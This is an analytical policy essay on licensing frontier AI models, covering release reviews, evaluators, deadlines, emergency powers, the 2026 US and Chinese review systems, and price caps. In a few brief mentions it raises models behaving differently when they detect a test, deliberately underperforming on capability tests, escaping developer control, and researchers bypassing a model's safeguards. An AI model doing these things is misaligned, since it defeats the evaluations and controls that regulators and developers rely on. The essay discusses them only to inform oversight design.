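If testers make n independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all fail, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand failed attempts put the rate below 3 in 10,000, which still allows for up to 30 successes a year if real attackers make 100,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, even when it can detect a test.

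Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem when they began licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, because the first full estimate of accident probabilities came out only in 1975. In the meantime they required thick containment buildings, backup cooling and wide safety margins, which inspectors could check without knowing the odds of a meltdown. An AI licence could likewise require several independent safeguards, a limit on what the model can do without human approval, and a gradual release that starts with a few thousand known customers.

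This answers part of the objection by giving the regulator something to inspect, but it provides no standard for deciding when a model with every required safeguard is still too dangerous. Without such a standard, a regulator may approve everything or refuse whatever its leaders dislike. The statute should at least specify the dangers that justify a refusal and the evidence needed to establish them.

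### Who does the testing

Drug companies run their own trials, and the FDA checks the data and inspects the sites. Nuclear applicants also do most of their own analysis. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors, usually two, at each running plant, and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Bank regulators station full-time examiners at the largest banks.

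The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on private firms that the government would recognise as independent verifiers. Supporters argue that a competitive market of verifiers can adapt faster than an agency. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a group that promotes this model. He says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who pays it. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had offered to legislators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Before the 2008 crisis, banks also paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's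 preliminary view could go to another. The regulator can prevent this kind of shopping around by choosing the evaluator itself and paying it from a levy on developers.

The government could also do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. But for a testing requirement to be effective, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

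The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators have an advantage over both arrangements because they can watch a model develop rather than depend on a file the company prepares. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff also praised the idea of independent monitors inside the companies, though the MONITOR Act leaves evaluation to private verifiers.

The presence of evaluators alone is not enough, however. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings of weakness, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. When an evaluator reports a serious danger, a named official should therefore have a deadline to act or explain in writing why not.

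### Deadlines and silence

The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug about ten months after accepting the application. The Comptroller of the Currency aims to decide on a complete bank charter application within 120 days. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The drug and reactor deadlines would be very long for an AI model, since rivals may match it within six months.

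The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Under the drug law of 1938, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the evidence inadequate but had no proof of harm. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly ruling the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. News that the drug caused birth defects arrived from Europe about a year later. In 1962 Congress changed the rule so that no new drug could be sold without explicit approval. Clinical trials, however, may still start 30 days after an application unless the FDA stops them.

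If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked regulator will approve the most complicated models, because they take the longest to assess. If it counts as refusal, a hostile or underfunded regulator can block a company without giving a reason. A compromise is to allow a small release when the regulator misses its deadline. Suppose the regulator has 15 days to say whether Kestrel's application is complete and 60 days to decide, which it can extend once by 30 days if it gives written reasons. If it still has not decided, Kestrel may serve a limited number of identified customers under monitoring and ask a court to order a decision.

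The deadline also matters for free speech. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights would argue that weights are code, and that requiring a licence to publish them is therefore a prior restraint.

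The government's best reply is that a model also does things. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because of what it did. On that reasoning, a regulator might refuse a licence because a model can break into hospital computers, though a refusal because the model criticises the president would be very hard to defend. Requiring a licence to train a model or use it internally is also less like restricting publication than requiring one to release its weights.

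An AI licensing law would be safer from a First Amendment challenge if it set a short fixed deadline for decisions, required written reasons, and provided fast court review in which the government bears the burden of proof. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship law because it did not guarantee a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. The Court held that the censor must go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. It later relaxed these requirements for permits unrelated to content, but it still expects definite standards.

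### Conditions and fees

A regulator can attach conditions to a licence instead of only granting or refusing it. It might let Kestrel release its model on condition that the company checks the identity of customers who ask for advanced biology help, keeps the weights on approved servers and reports serious incidents within 72 hours.

An unusual condition in the SAFE AI Act would, according to Hashim and colleagues, let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

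Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, but limiting the growth of inputs does not hold capabilities to the same rate. If a licence lets a developer increase its training compute fourfold each year, and better techniques halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the developer's effective compute grows by 4 × 2^(12/8), or about elevenfold, each year. To hold effective growth to fourfold, the regulator would have to allow only a 1.4-fold annual increase in actual compute, and lower that figure whenever techniques began to improve faster.

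A limit on capabilities avoids this but requires a way to measure them. A score on a public test is a poor measure, because the developer can train the model for the test or make it do badly on purpose. It may be better for the licence to list a few events, such as a model completing a month of AI research unaided, and require a pause for review when one occurs.

Fees matter less than they seem to. The nuclear commission charges applicants about $300 an hour for staff time, while NuScale, an American reactor developer, spent more than $500 million preparing and defending one design. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug with clinical data. Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992 so the agency could hire more reviewers and decide faster.

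Suppose the AI regulator assigns 100 experts to Kestrel's model for 90 days, at $400,000 a year each including overheads. The review would cost about $10 million, which a frontier developer could easily pay. The fee should be due whatever the decision and go into a common fund, so that the regulator gains nothing by approving. Smaller applicants, if the law covers any, could pay less.

### When the model changes

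Frontier developers adjust their models constantly, so a licence that covered only one exact version would be out of date almost at once. Nuclear plants also change, and their operators may alter equipment without the regulator's prior approval if the change does not conflict with the licence's technical terms and would cause no more than a minimal increase in the risk or consequences of an accident. Operators must keep a written evaluation of each change, which inspectors can read.

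Drug companies sort manufacturing changes by importance. A major change needs approval first, a moderate one needs notice, and a minor one goes into the annual report. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can also approve a plan for future changes. The manufacturer describes what it will change and how it will test the result, and needs no new application as long as it follows the plan.

An AI licence could combine these. Kestrel might be allowed to correct errors and shorten answers without notice. It would have to notify the regulator before giving the model a new tool, such as the ability to make payments. It would need fresh approval to weaken a safeguard, publish the weights or train the model much further. The licence should classify changes by their effect on danger, because a small change to the weights can remove a safeguard, while a large one may only improve the model's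 Portuguese.

Developers can misuse this system by splitting one large change into twenty small ones. The rule should therefore measure each change against the version the regulator last reviewed. The evaluators should also repeat the full tests every few months.

### Suspending and revoking the licence

Federal administrative law normally requires an agency to give a licensee written notice and a chance to correct the problem before withdrawing its licence, except when the violation is wilful or public safety requires faster action. An AI statute should specify who can invoke that exception and how soon a court will review it.

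Bank law provides a model for restricting a company in steps. As a bank's capital falls below set levels, its regulator must restrict its growth, then its dividends and managers' pay, and finally close it, usually within 90 days after it becomes critically undercapitalised. A frontier developer that failed a security inspection might first lose permission to train larger models, then permission to use its best model for research. It would lose permission to serve customers only if the danger came from serving them.

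Several proposals focus on emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call reports in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If training costs keep falling at their past rate, matching a given model would by then cost about a fifth as much.

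The threshold for using such powers has caused a bitter argument. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

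The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the damage figures. A stolen model might cause no harm for a year while the thieves learned to use it. Drug law has an emergency power with nearly the same test, an "imminent hazard" to public health, and the government has rarely used it. Its best-known use was against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. A standard of serious and probable harm, with a quick hearing after the order, would give regulators more discretion without letting them stop a model arbitrarily.

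Penalties have to match the money at stake. ObjectSecurity notes that the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill set a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of violation. A model with sales of $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would take less than 2 per cent of revenue. The Ban Superintelligence Act is much harsher, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst offenders and ten-year bans from the industry for individual employees. Fines set as a share of revenue would deter companies without making engineers fear prison over a reporting mistake.

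Revoking a licence does little once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Publishing weights should therefore require separate approval and stricter tests, in which experts try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model. Defenders of open models argue that outside researchers also find and fix flaws in them. That is a good reason to approve most open releases, though a mistaken release still cannot be undone.

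### Registration and the power to block

A government can get some of these benefits through registration, which requires a company to identify itself and report but not to get approval. The first FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, included a public registry of frontier developers, disclosure of their owners and incident reports within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Registration causes no delay, raises fewer free-speech problems than approval and gives the regulator a contact in an emergency.

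A power to block releases would let the government act on what the reports contain. In the version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, private verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release. This would put the burden of proof on the government, much as Freedman v. Maryland did for film censors. The government would also have to go to court before a release could be blocked, and a report every six months could arrive well after the release.

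Merger law offers a remedy. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days. They may then go ahead unless the agencies ask for more information or sue. Under a similar rule for AI, Kestrel would give the regulator notice and test results 30 days before releasing a model or putting it to major internal use. Most models would then go out on time, and the regulator could ask for longer to review the few that worried it.

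If a model's faults show gradually and its developer can withdraw it, requiring the developer to give notice and letting the regulator block the model will usually be enough. A full licence makes more sense for open weights, or for a model that might help start an epidemic, because a court order would come too late. It also makes sense if the regulator expects to find serious faults in a large share of applications. If it expects to approve 99 in 100, it will spend most of its effort on harmless models.

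Both lighter forms could weaken safety if Congress used them to override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state AI laws, and a Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with similar preemption, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state rules. This keeps state protections in place, but a developer might need approval from several governments for the same model.

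### What a 90-day review costs

Suppose Kestrel expects its new model to earn $20 billion a year, and the law makes it wait 90 days. The wait defers about $4.9 billion in revenue ($20 billion × 90/365).

The true cost is probably lower. If the model goes on sale 90 days later and stays on sale for as long, Kestrel earns the same money 90 days later. At 10 per cent interest, that delay costs about $0.5 billion on a year's sales. But if a rival's model will replace Kestrel's on a fixed date, Kestrel loses those 90 days of sales. Even then, it saves the cost of serving those customers, and many of them will keep paying for its older model.

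The cost to society is different again. Customers lose 90 days of the value they would have received above the price, which could be large if the model speeds up medical research. But some of Kestrel's lost revenue goes to competitors and is not lost to society. The figures of $0.5 billion and $4.9 billion are still useful as low and high cases.

A review is worth doing when it reduces expected harm by more than it costs. If a disaster would cause damage D, and the review lowers the disaster's probability by Δp, the condition is Δp × D > cost.

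| Damage if the disaster happens | Reduction in probability needed at a cost of $0.5 billion | Reduction needed at a cost of $4.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50 percentage points | Impossible |
| $100 billion | 0.5 points | 4.9 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |

In the high case, the review pays for itself if it prevents one trillion-dollar disaster in about 200 releases. US agencies value a death prevented at around $13 million when they weigh safety rules, so preventing about 380 expected deaths per review could also justify the cost. That figure can be far above the 50 casualties in Anthropic's draft without contradiction, because the cost of a review applies to every model, while a blocking order applies only to a model that someone has found to be dangerous.

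The expected benefit of the review depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose Kestrel's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, and the review has a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault and getting it fixed. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, just above the high cost estimate. If the tests catch only one fault in ten, the benefit falls to $1 billion, and the review is worthwhile only at the low cost estimate.

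Kestrel's review also brings less benefit if an open-weight model with the same fault will appear six months later and nobody will review it, because Kestrel's review then mostly postpones the disaster. If people use those six months to prevent a third of the damage, the $5 billion benefit falls to about $1.7 billion.

A drafter has more control over the cost than over these probabilities. If evaluators start work during training and finish 60 days of testing while Kestrel is still preparing the product, only 30 days of delay remain, and the deferred revenue falls from $4.9 billion to $1.6 billion.

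## Licensing in practice: release reviews in the United States and filing in China

In 2026, US officials were already reviewing AI models before release, although Congress had not passed any of the statutes it is considering. China has required companies to register public chatbots since 2023. Neither government calls its reviews licensing, but both have kept finished products from customers, so the two systems offer some evidence of how a licence works in practice.

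### The American reviews

At first the companies restricted their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity capabilities, with selected partners instead of the public, according to The Information. Anthropic chose the partners itself through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

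President Trump set up a more formal process on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

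Participation is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order also rules out using it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5 for the general public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected partners. On 12 June Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

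Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new regulation normally requires (Lawfare). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called it unprecedented to impose a licence requirement on these grounds that covers every foreign person in the world.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic says that weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same flaws. According to S&P Global, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau replied that the letter was based on the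 government's own evaluation of the risks. But the government did not publish its reasons at the time, as Just Security noted, so outsiders have mostly Anthropic's account.

Commerce let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for tests. A regulator could have made all of these licence conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

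On 25 June an unnamed source said that two White House offices had asked, but not ordered, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company began with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The Information reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI's wording is consistent with that account, but also with OpenAI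 only sending officials a list of partners.

OpenAI then scheduled the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The White House had cleared the release after technical tests, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

On 17 July CNBC reported that officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models. Its story, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. One said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases to selected partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

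These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the official was talking about releases, while CNBC's sources were mostly talking about the partners who get a model first. The June order already gave officials a part in choosing those partners. Still, the denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's public use of the word "approve" two and a half weeks earlier.

### The unpublished framework

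The June order directed agencies to design a framework for these voluntary reviews. They finished it on 1 August and presented it to selected companies on 4 August. The White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so the companies were relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

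Outsiders know the framework's contents only from unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It excludes open models.

The order classified the cyber tests but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

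In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, while officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Companies that know the rules can prepare their evidence early and plan launches around the review, while others may discover only a month before launch that officials expect to see their model, or may never learn that they could have volunteered for review.

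The disadvantage is probably modest for now, because few small developers have a state-of-the-art model and the framework doesn't cover open models. It would matter more to a newcomer like Kestrel in its early years, with one excellent closed model and no contacts in Washington.

The test questions have to stay secret so that developers cannot game them, but that does not explain the secrecy about who is covered, how to apply and how long a review takes. Publishing those details would not reveal the questions.

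### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies. The vice president said the administration would rather work with them than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In October Trump put a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

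The accord set no dates for its four commitments. On 3 December the Force and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to hire an external safety auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also try to have an independent board committee meet by then to check whether it is keeping its promises.

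The White House published these commitments, so they are better documented than anything in the August framework. But they are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with an auditor who had not yet looked at a model.

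### The case for calling it licensing

Adam Conner, in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026), calls the American arrangement "de facto" licensing. His open questions include which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows the order's own terms more closely and describes it as stopping short of formal licensing. It warns that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

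Whether a developer can really decline depends on what it expects to happen if it does. OpenAI received its request while a rival's best model was still under government restrictions. Suppose Kestrel is asked to delay a launch by 13 days and thinks that refusing might lead to a shutdown. If it considers only lost sales, it should agree whenever the chance of a shutdown is greater than 13 days divided by the shutdown's length. That threshold is 72 per cent for an 18-day shutdown, so Kestrel might well refuse, but it falls to 14 per cent for a 90-day shutdown. Kestrel can't know the length in advance, and a limited preview during the delay would bring in some revenue, so it will probably agree.

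In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court treated a Rhode Island commission's letters to book distributors as an unconstitutional system of censorship. The letters, sent in the 1950s, listed titles the commission thought unsuitable for the young and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and police officers visited to check. To rely on this precedent, an AI developer would first have to show that restricting its model restricts speech and that the government's request carried a threat.

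The American system lacks most of the protections that normally come with a licence:

- **A statute.** Congress has not authorised the framework. The letter to Anthropic probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but an Anthropic customer has sued, arguing that Commerce exceeded its powers under the law.
- **Published criteria.** The threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished.
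- **A deadline.** The 30 days in the order limit how early the government gets access. They do not oblige it to reach a conclusion.
- **Reasons.** Commerce did not explain its concern in the letter to Anthropic, and the order does not require officials to explain a request.
- **An appeal.** The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The 2018 export law also exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary court review, which leaves mainly claims that the department broke the Constitution or went beyond the statute.

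Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an obvious interest in taking this position, having just lost its main product for 18 days, but its complaint matches the list above.

The informal system was fast, though. OpenAI's general release came 13 days after its preview, and Anthropic's dispute ended in less than three weeks, while a formal review might well take 90 days. Speed also matters when a real danger appears suddenly, and a statute could preserve it by allowing emergency orders followed by a quick hearing.

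### China's filing system

China's rules are much easier to find than those in the United States. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the mainland public a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice that phrase covers most public chatbots and image generators. A company that only trains a model, or uses it internally, does not have to file. An app built on a model that has already been filed usually goes through a simpler registration with a provincial office.

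The company first tests its own service or hires someone to test it. A technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups, and it became the basis of a national standard in 2025. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

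The 2024 standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When the company tests the model on 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, some of them about Chinese politics and history. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of those it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything. People must also check at least 4,000 items of training data.

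The provincial office then reviews the paperwork and tests the model before passing the application to the national regulator, which may test it again. The Interim Measures set no deadline for this, and practitioners commonly allow three to six months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked others in the industry, guessed what to change and passed the second time, after months.

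The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. By the end of 2025 the total was above 700, so it approved more than one a day on average that year. It publishes the successful filings but not the refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate how often applicants fail. Readers can also learn little about frontier models from the list, because many of the services are narrow products for a single industry.

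These figures suggest that a government can run a large-scale compulsory review of AI services without stopping the industry. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to the same CNBC story. The filing rules did not keep China's developers far from the frontier, though the developers might have moved faster without them.

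The system offers much less evidence about how to prevent catastrophes, because its tests are mainly meant to control content. The 2024 standard mentioned long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or help make weapons, but included no tests for them. The pass marks would also be far too low for such dangers. A model that refuses 95 per cent of forbidden questions still answers one in twenty, which may be tolerable for rude jokes about officials but not for instructions to make a virus.

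China also avoids the word "licence", because a licence would fall under its Administrative Licensing Law of 2003. That law normally gives an agency 20 working days to decide on an application, requires written reasons for a refusal and lets the applicant challenge it. It also prevents ministries from creating licences through their own rules, such as the Interim Measures. Calling the process a "filing" lets the regulator block a service without taking on these duties, much as the word "voluntary" does in Washington.

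### A checklist for telling a licence from pressure

The name of a scheme is therefore a poor guide, and a reader can learn more by asking these questions of any bill, order or agreement.

| Question | American reviews in 2026 | China's filing system |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a company that goes ahead without permission? | No stated penalty, but Commerce can send an export letter | The regulator can suspend the service |
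| Which law allows a refusal? | None for the framework; a disputed use of export law for Anthropic | Ministry-level rules |
| Can a newcomer find out whether it is covered and how to pass? | No | Mostly |
| When must the government decide? | No date | No date for the security assessment |
| Must it give written reasons? | No | Not under the filing rules |
| Who can overturn the decision? | A court, on narrow grounds | On paper, a higher office or a court |
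| Do the tests measure the danger that justifies the scheme? | Outsiders cannot tell | Yes for political content, no for catastrophes |
| Does the government publish its decisions? | Not systematically | Approvals only |

The first question shows whether companies need permission in practice, whatever the scheme is called. If they do, the next five show whether the scheme is lawful and fair. A missing deadline is easy to fix by amendment, but without a statute or a right of appeal, a company has little to rely on when officials change their minds. The seventh question matters most to the public, because a scheme could satisfy all the others and still test for the wrong thing.

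If two companies had equally dangerous models and one had friends in the government, a workable licence would let the other use published criteria and past decisions to show a judge that officials had treated it worse. Neither country's system currently provides enough evidence to do that.

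## Capping prices

Few people have proposed limiting what a company like Kestrel may charge, and the licensing bills of 2026 deal with dangerous models rather than prices. Among scholars, Narechania came close in 2022, when he concluded that machine learning might need rate regulation. *After the AI Crash*, a white paper summarised in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, lists utility-style regulation among reforms Congress could consider if AI investment sets off an economic crash. The neutrality rule that Vanderbilt Law School describes would forbid unreasonable price differences between similar customers, but it would still allow a developer to overcharge all of them equally.

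Many people have price control in mind when they call AI a utility. Sitaraman counts high prices among the abuses that utility law tries to prevent, and demands for a cap would probably grow quickly if one developer pulled far ahead of the rest. Regulators usually either set a price based on the company's costs or adjust last year's price by a formula.

### Cost of service

Under cost-of-service regulation, the commission first works out how much revenue the company needs:

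required revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

It then divides that total by the quantity the company expects to sell (American Affairs, *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?*).

Osprey, an invented developer much larger than Kestrel, spends $30 billion a year on electricity, staff and other operating costs. Its rate base, the money it has put into chips and trained models less past depreciation, is $40 billion, and the regulator allows a 10 per cent return on it, or $4 billion a year. Osprey sells 10 quadrillion tokens a year, or 10 billion lots of a million. If the regulator spreads recovery of the $40 billion evenly over four years, Osprey needs $30 billion for operating costs, $10 billion for depreciation and $4 billion for the return in the first year. That totals $44 billion, or $4.40 per million tokens. If customers must pay off the whole investment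 in one year, depreciation rises to $40 billion, the total to $74 billion and the price to $7.40.

| Assumption | Depreciation | Return | Required revenue | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts four years | $10 billion | $4 billion | $44 billion | $4.40 |
| Everything lasts one year | $40 billion | $4 billion | $74 billion | $7.40 |
| $25 billion of chips last five years, $15 billion of models last one | $20 billion | $4 billion | $54 billion | $5.40 |
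| Everything lasts four years, with a 25 per cent return | $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion | $5.00 |

The lifetime of Osprey's assets affects the price much more than the allowed return does, although rate cases for power companies often turn into long fights over the return. Raising the return from 10 to 25 per cent adds 60 cents to the price, while cutting the lifetime from four years to one adds $3.

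Nobody knows how long a model will stay worth paying for. If the regulator assumes four years of use and a rival makes Osprey's models and chips obsolete after one, customers will have paid back only $10 billion, and somebody will have to bear the remaining $30 billion loss.

The calculation also needs a sales forecast. Suppose Osprey sells twice as many tokens as the regulator expected and this adds $20 billion to its operating costs. It would then need $64 billion but collect $88 billion, because the price is still $4.40. A commission can tolerate forecasting errors when electricity use changes by a few per cent a year. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third, so a price based on last year's sales would have been badly wrong before it took effect.

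Extra sales do not always lower the average cost, either. American Affairs gives the example of North Dakota, where the grid had spare capacity. Between 2019 and 2024, the state had the fastest growth in electricity demand of any state and the steepest fall in retail prices. Utilities elsewhere now have to pay more for new capacity than they did for the old, so each new customer raises the average cost. Anthropic had a similar problem in the third quarter, when it met some demand with expensive short-term computing.

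When sales fall short, the regulator has to decide who pays for the idle equipment. The Ohio power company AEP cut its forecast of demand from new data centres from about 30 gigawatts to 13, according to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*. AEP now makes large data centres sign 12-year contracts and pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Without these contracts, households might have had to pay for unneeded wires.

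AI developers face the same risk but have no captive households to pass it on to. If Osprey's sales halved and its costs stayed the same, the formula would set the price at $8.80. Customers with a choice would leave, which would push the price up again. Cost-of-service pricing therefore works only if customers can't switch suppliers. It suits local power lines and might suit some locked-in customers of an AI company, but not a market in which people can switch in a fortnight.

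### Which costs count

A regulator lets a company recover only prudent costs. It usually judges prudence by what a reasonable manager would have done with the information available at the time, so a prudent decision can still turn out badly. Some regulators apply a harsher test and ask whether the asset is "used and useful". Under that test, investors pay for a power station that never opens, even if building it looked prudent when construction began.

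The choice would matter a lot for failed training runs. Suppose $6 billion of Osprey's rate base went into runs that never produced a usable model. If the regulator excludes that money, the rate base falls to $34 billion and the four-year price from $4.40 to $4.19.

Excluding failures from the price cap saves less than it appears to, because investors then need a higher return on the successes. Investors who put $100 into training, lose $15 of it on failures and want a 10 per cent return overall need $110 back from the $85 that succeeded, a return of about 29 per cent. If the regulator excludes failures and also holds the return on successes to 10 per cent, investors will stop paying for risky research. Drug companies make the same argument about failed drugs. The argument is good but incomplete, because a company compensated for all its failures has no reason to avoid careless ones.

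In a prudence review, the regulator would struggle to separate carelessness from bad luck. Customers shouldn't have to pay for a run that crashed because nobody had tested the code, but a run that showed that a promising method didn't work is ordinary research, and may have saved the company from a bigger mistake. To tell them apart afterward, the regulator would need people who could have run the experiment themselves, and it would be competing with Osprey to hire them. It may be better to let the company charge customers for a fixed research budget, perhaps a percentage of revenue, and pay for anything above it itself.

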